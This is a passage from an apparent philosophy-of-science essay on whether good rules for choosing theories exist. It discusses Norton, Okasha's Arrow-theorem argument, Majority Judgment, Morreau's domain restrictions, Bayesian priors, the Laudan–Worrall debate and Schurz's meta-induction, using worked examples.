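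An obvious objection is that we learned those facts by induction too. Chemists inferred that elements are uniform from many earlier experiments, and those inferences relied on other facts. Norton answers that the facts of a mature science support one another, like the stones of an arch, so none of them has to come first. This is a plausible description of chemistry, but it is less helpful to someone studying a new disease, who has few established facts and still has to choose a model. Cross-validation is useful there because it assumes little beyond independent observations from an unchanging source. Norton can reply that this assumption is itself a factual claim about the data, and that cross-validation fails where it is false.

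Norton therefore denies that any rule can choose a model from the data alone, and that criteria such as simplicity have the same authority in every field. The theory supports the claim that good procedures exist for a stated goal and stated assumptions, if those assumptions are true.

### Arrow's theorem applied to theories

Kuhn thought that scientists have many acceptable ways to combine their criteria. Okasha asked whether there is any such way, and treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories. Suppose three criteria rank theories A, B and C as follows.

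| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Theory A ranks above theory B on accuracy and scope, B ranks above theory C on accuracy and simplicity, and C ranks above A on simplicity and scope. A majority of the criteria therefore favors A over B, B over C, and C over A, so majority voting gives no overall ranking. Comparing the theories in pairs and keeping the winner each time always selects the theory introduced last. For example, if the first pair is A and B, A wins and then loses to C, but if the first pair is B and C, B wins and then loses to A.

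The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is not limited to majority voting. Applied to theories, Arrow's conditions for a rule that turns several rankings into one are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
- Weak Pareto: if one theory ranks above another on every criterion, it ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
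- Non-dictatorship: there is no criterion whose preference for one theory over another always settles their overall order.

With at least three theories and a finite number of criteria, no rule meets all four conditions.

A reasonable rule, such as a points system, can break the independence condition. Suppose a theory gets two points for each criterion on which it ranks first, one for each on which it ranks second and none for ranking last. In the example, all three theories get three points. Now suppose someone re-examines simplicity and finds that A is simpler than C, so that the order on simplicity becomes B, A, C. A then has four points and B has three, so A has moved ahead of B even though their order is the same as before on every criterion.

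A short argument shows why a dictator appears when there are only two criteria. Suppose that accuracy favors A over B, simplicity favors B over A, and the rule ranks A at least as high as B. By independence, the rule must rank A at least as high as B whenever the criteria disagree about them in this way. Now suppose that, from best to worst, accuracy ranks the models A, B, C and simplicity ranks them B, C, A. Both criteria put B above C, so B ranks above C overall. Since A ranks at least as high as B, A also ranks above C. But only accuracy favors A over C, so the rule has followed accuracy over simplicity. Repeating these steps with other pairs shows that accuracy is decisive for every pair. If the rule had ranked B above A at the start, simplicity would have been the dictator.

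An empiricist might make accuracy the dictator and use simplicity only to break ties. Okasha rejects this rule because real data contain noise. Under it, the hypothesis that the bus follows a three-day cycle would beat the hypothesis that it comes at noon, just because the cycle fits the three arrivals exactly. Majority voting among the criteria works when there are only two theories, as in Kuhn's main historical examples, but climate scientists, for example, compare many models at once.

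Okasha assumes that scientists agree on the criteria and on how the theories rank by each of them. He argues that even this much agreement would not be enough to produce an acceptable overall ranking. His argument challenges the claim that good procedures exist, without disputing that science has fixed standards.

### Criteria that carry more than rankings

Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that rankings leave out how much better one option is than another. AIC uses this information. In the earlier pair of models, B has two more parameters than A and a log-likelihood three units higher, so AIC selects B. If the gain were only 1.5 units, AIC would select A. B fits better and A is simpler in both cases, so a rule based only on rankings could not distinguish them.

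However finely we measure each criterion, we also need some way to compare amounts on different criteria. AIC does this by treating one parameter as worth one unit of log-likelihood. If each criterion has a natural zero, percentages are enough. Suppose a new theory has 10% less scope than an old one but is 15% more accurate. We could multiply the ratios to get 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035, which slightly favors the new theory, whatever units we use.

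Once we allow gains in fit to be compared with losses in simplicity, many rules satisfy the rest of Arrow's conditions, which brings back Kuhn's problem of having too many. But in statistics, the derivation of a criterion can set the exchange rate between fit and simplicity. AIC's rate of one unit of log-likelihood per parameter follows from its assumptions and the aim of predicting new data, while BIC's rate follows from a different aim. This supports the claim that good procedures exist once someone has stated a goal and assumptions.

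Outside statistics, this information is often missing. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, gives the example of Darwin's theory in 1859. The idea of fitness was vague and the theory didn't explain how heredity works, so nobody could have measured exactly how well it fitted the data. Stegenga's reply to Okasha, also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that scientists can rarely compare amounts across criteria. *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* concludes that they would need to make implausibly fine distinctions to do so. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts that this solution works for only part of science.

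Grades are a compromise between rankings and measurements. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) suggests how an astronomer might have graded the two systems around 1600.

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very good |

Boyer-Kassem recommends a rule called Majority Judgment, which compares the median grades. Here both medians are Good, and Ptolemy wins the tie-break because his other two grades are closer together. If the astronomer gives simplicity double weight, Copernicus wins, with two grades of Very good, one Good and one Bad against Ptolemy's two Good and two Fair.

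Infinitely many rules based on grades satisfy conditions like Arrow's. Boyer-Kassem narrows them down to Majority Judgment by adding a condition that limits the effect of mistaken grades. But the astronomer still has to choose the weights and use one scale for every criterion, so that Good means the same for simplicity as for accuracy. The method makes Kuhn's disagreement easier to describe but doesn't settle it.

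### Rankings that cannot occur

Morreau rejects the condition of unrestricted domain. The data affect which of two theories fits better, but not which is simpler. If Copernicus's system is simpler than Ptolemy's in some definite sense, no observation could have changed that. A rule for choosing theories therefore need not deal with every combination of rankings. Rankings by fit are limited too, because a special case of a theory can never fit the data better than the theory itself.

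These restrictions can be severe. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if we allow ties, so there are more than 2.2 billion ways to pair a ranking by one criterion with a ranking by another. In Morreau's invented example, there are 511 possible data sets and the simplicity ranking is always the same, so at most 511 pairs can occur.

Okasha concedes that unrestricted domain is the wrong condition for simplicity. But Arrow's result also holds for many restricted sets of rankings, so rejecting the condition does not prove that a good rule exists. Okasha describes the case where one criterion is fixed and the other varies as unresolved, except for an example by the economist John Weymark in which neither criterion allows ties.

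Even a crude rule can satisfy the remaining conditions. Suppose that no two theories are equally simple, and that we always put the simplest theory first and rank the others by accuracy. No theory beats the first one on both criteria, so weak Pareto holds. Changing the accuracy of other theories never alters the order of a given pair, so independence holds. Neither criterion is a dictator, because simplicity decides every comparison with the first theory and accuracy decides the rest. But this is a terrible rule, because it prefers the simplest theory however poorly it fits the data.

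The rule is bad partly because it lets simplicity outweigh accuracy for one pair of theories and accuracy outweigh simplicity for another pair ranked the same way. Morreau considers a further condition, neutrality, which rules this out by requiring the same verdict whenever the criteria rank two theories in the same way. Morreau proves that a neutral rule must violate weak Pareto or have a dictator if every possible pattern of rankings of three theories could arise for some three theories on some possible data. In the invented example, twelve theories and 52 data sets are enough to produce every pattern.

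Requiring neutrality across all of science may be unreasonable, because simplicity may deserve more weight in physics than in ecology. Within one field, scientists would probably want to treat similar cases alike. Nobody has shown whether real theories produce enough patterns for Morreau's proof to apply. For now, this reply weakens the argument that no good procedure exists, but it doesn't identify one.

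### Bayesian updating as one rule for all evidence

Bayesian updating is the leading candidate for a rule that covers every kind of evidence. Nola and Sankey call it the heir of inductivism, the tradition that Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend all rejected. For competing theories, the rule is

probability of a theory after the evidence ∝ prior probability × probability of the evidence if the theory is true.

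The same calculation works for medical tests, copied essays and supernovae, as long as each theory implies a probability for the evidence. Supporters also argue that it is the only coherent way to revise beliefs. If someone plans to revise them differently, a bookmaker who knows the plan can offer bets that each seem fair to that person but together guarantee a loss.

In Okasha's framework, the Bayesian rule combines two criteria, the prior and the likelihood, by multiplying them. It avoids Arrow's result because it uses the sizes of these probabilities, not just the order in which they rank the theories. If theory A has a prior of 0.5 and theory B has a prior of 0.4, and the evidence has a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.2 under B, the products are 0.05 and 0.08, so B ranks higher. If B's prior is 0.2 instead, its product is 0.04 and A ranks higher, although each criterion still ranks the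 two theories in the same order as before.

The usual objection is that the rule needs a prior but does not supply one. Suppose two passengers compare the hypothesis that the bus aims to arrive at noon every day with the hypothesis that it follows the three-day cycle. The three arrivals are 3.8 times as probable under the cycle. One passenger initially gave odds of 1,000 to 1 for noon. The other had heard that three drivers work in strict rotation and thought the hypotheses equally probable. Both update correctly, but the first now gives about 260 to 1 for noon and the second gives 3.8 to 1 for the cycle.

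With more data, they will probably agree. If the cycle is real, the odds in its favor typically grow by a factor of 3.8 every three days, so even the skeptical passenger should favor it after about 16 days. Someone who started at a million to one against the cycle would need about a month. No number of days is enough for every possible prior, and a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data.

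Some Bayesians accept that priors are personal. Okasha notes that, on this view, people could rank theories by prior probability in any order, and that criteria such as simplicity and fruitfulness plausibly help determine the priors. Kuhn's two scientists could then both be good Bayesians who differ only in their priors. Other Bayesians look for priors that everyone should adopt. This can go wrong, as in the dark energy case, where the Jeffreys prior gave the most weight to values that astronomers had already ruled out.

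The calculation also covers only theories that someone has thought of. In 1900, no astronomer could have calculated how probable Mercury's orbit was under general relativity, because Einstein did not complete the theory until 1915. A Bayesian can reserve some probability for "none of the above", but this option gives no definite probability to any observation.

Norton doubts that probabilities suit every problem. One example is a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, each equally likely to win. Under the standard rules, the tickets' probabilities must add up to 100%, but they would exceed that if each ticket had the same positive probability and total zero if each had zero probability. Bayesians can relax those rules, and scientists seldom face such a lottery, so this is a stronger objection to calling the Bayesian method universal than to using it.

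Bayesians therefore support the claim that good procedures exist given assumptions, including the prior. They also defend a fixed standard for how evidence should change beliefs. They need not claim that a rule based only on data exists, and those who treat priors as personal deny that one does. To that extent, they can agree with Kuhn.

### Must some standards stay fixed?

In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that scientists can have good reasons to change their methods and aims as well as their theories. Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, says Laudan was opposing the view that aims justify methods and methods justify theories, but never the reverse. On that view, scientists who disagree about aims have no way to settle the disagreement. Laudan thought that aims, methods and theories can each help justify the others. For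 example, when doctors discovered that patients often feel better merely because they expect to, they had a reason to improve their drug trials by comparing new drugs with dummy pills.

John Worrall objected that if every standard can change, nobody can show that science has made progress. Suppose followers of Descartes require a theory of the planets to explain motion by contact between bodies, while followers of Newton require only accurate laws. Newton's theory of gravity is then progress by Newton's standard but a step backward by Descartes's. If no standard is fixed, each verdict is right relative to its own standard, which Worrall considered relativism.

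Laudan replied that even if scientists had reasoned in the same way since antiquity, that wouldn't show their way of reasoning was good. He therefore proposed to treat each rule of method as a factual claim of the form "if you want this result, do that", which we can test against the historical record. The M4 contest, for example, gives evidence for the rule "if you want accurate forecasts, combine several methods".

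Testing rules of method requires a further principle. Laudan's is roughly that if one kind of action has achieved an aim more consistently than another, we should expect it to go on doing so. Worrall answered that we can always ask for further reasons, so at some point we have to assert basic principles without proof. Sankey sides with Laudan, arguing that science never requires ultimate proof and that Laudan's approach lets us correct methods, and even the principle, as evidence comes in.

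Laudan and Worrall disagree less than they seem to. Laudan's principle is a standard that stays fixed while we use it to compare methods, and Laudan denied having claimed that all methods change. Worrall admitted that basic principles have no proof, so he can hardly object that Laudan's principle lacks one. They disagree more about how much of scientific method is fixed than about whether any of it is.

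Worrall's worry remains for aims, because Laudan's tests compare methods that serve the same aim. Newton's theory counts as progress for anyone who wants accurate predictions, but no record of successes will show a follower of Descartes that prediction matters more than a mechanism. People can judge the past only by aims that someone holds, and Sankey's defense relies on the aims scientists hold now.

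Worrall defends the claim that science has fixed standards, while Laudan denies that most of its methods and aims are fixed. Laudan's conditional rules are a version of the claim that good procedures exist for a stated goal. Neither position requires a rule based only on data, because both philosophers could accept that scientists rely on background knowledge.

### Meta-induction

Laudan's principle assumes that methods with a good record will keep doing well. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to justify relying on past success without that assumption. Schurz's proposal, meta-induction, is to forecast by imitating whichever accessible predictors have done best so far. A predictor can be a person, a statistical model or a fortune teller, and it is accessible if we can see its forecasts and its record.

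The simplest version follows whichever forecaster has the best record so far, and it can fail badly. Suppose two forecasters predict each day whether the bus will be late, and we follow the first when their records are equal. On day one the first is wrong and the second is right, so we switch to the second. On day two the second is wrong and the first is right, so their records are equal again and we switch back. If this continues for 100 days, each forecaster is wrong 50 times and we are wrong 100 times.

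The remedy is to average the forecasts, giving more weight to predictors with better records. In this example, the weights stay close to equal, so we forecast a chance of about 50% every day and lose roughly as much as each forecaster. Suppose that each day's loss is between 0 and 1 and that averaging two forecasts never gives a loss above the average of their losses. Then, with m predictors, n days and suitable weights,

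our average loss ≤ best predictor's average loss + √(ln m / 2n).

With ten predictors, the last term is 0.11 after 100 days, 0.034 after 1,000 and 0.011 after 10,000. Unlike the guarantee for cross-validation, this bound holds for any sequence of events, even if an opponent chooses each day's outcome after seeing the forecasts.

Schurz concludes that, in every possible world, meta-induction does at least as well in the long run as any other method we can access. So we have a reason to use it even if we don't know whether nature is orderly. Schurz then appeals to experience. Scientific induction has so far predicted better than its rivals, so by meta-induction we should favor it now. This justification holds only while scientific induction keeps its better record, and it requires an agreed way to score that record.

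The guarantee has other limits:

- It is only relative. If every accessible predictor is bad, meta-induction is bad too.
- It is weak in the short run. With ten predictors and three days of data, the last term is 0.62, so it would hardly help with the three bus arrivals.
- It needs forecasts that we can average. If each forecast must be a plain yes or no, an opponent who knows our rule can make us wrong every day. Choosing at random helps only if the opponent can't foresee the choice.
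- It concerns prediction, so it would hardly help the archaeologist with the bone fragments.

David Wolpert replied that meta-induction is still subject to the no-free-lunch theorems, because it does no better than any other method when averaged over all sequences of events. He accepts the guarantee, but says it describes how the errors of different methods are related and is not evidence that any one of them will predict well.

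Three days of bus arrivals show how both can be right. A forecast's loss is its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the bus is late and 0 if it is on time. One forecaster always forecasts 1. A second copies whichever of "always late" and "never late" has done better so far, and forecasts 0.5 when they are tied. Across the eight possible histories, each forecaster's total loss averages 1.5. The second forecaster does worse than the first in four histories, but never by more than 1, and does better in two, by 2.5 if the bus is never late.

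The imitator accepts small losses in many worlds in exchange for large gains in a few. This is sensible for someone who has no idea which world they are in and wants to avoid falling far behind any available method. Someone who cares about expected performance needs a probability distribution over worlds, which Schurz's theorem doesn't provide. So the theorem supports, under unusually weak assumptions, the claim that good procedures exist for a stated goal. It doesn't establish a rule that uses only the data, because the user must still choose the predictors and how to score them.
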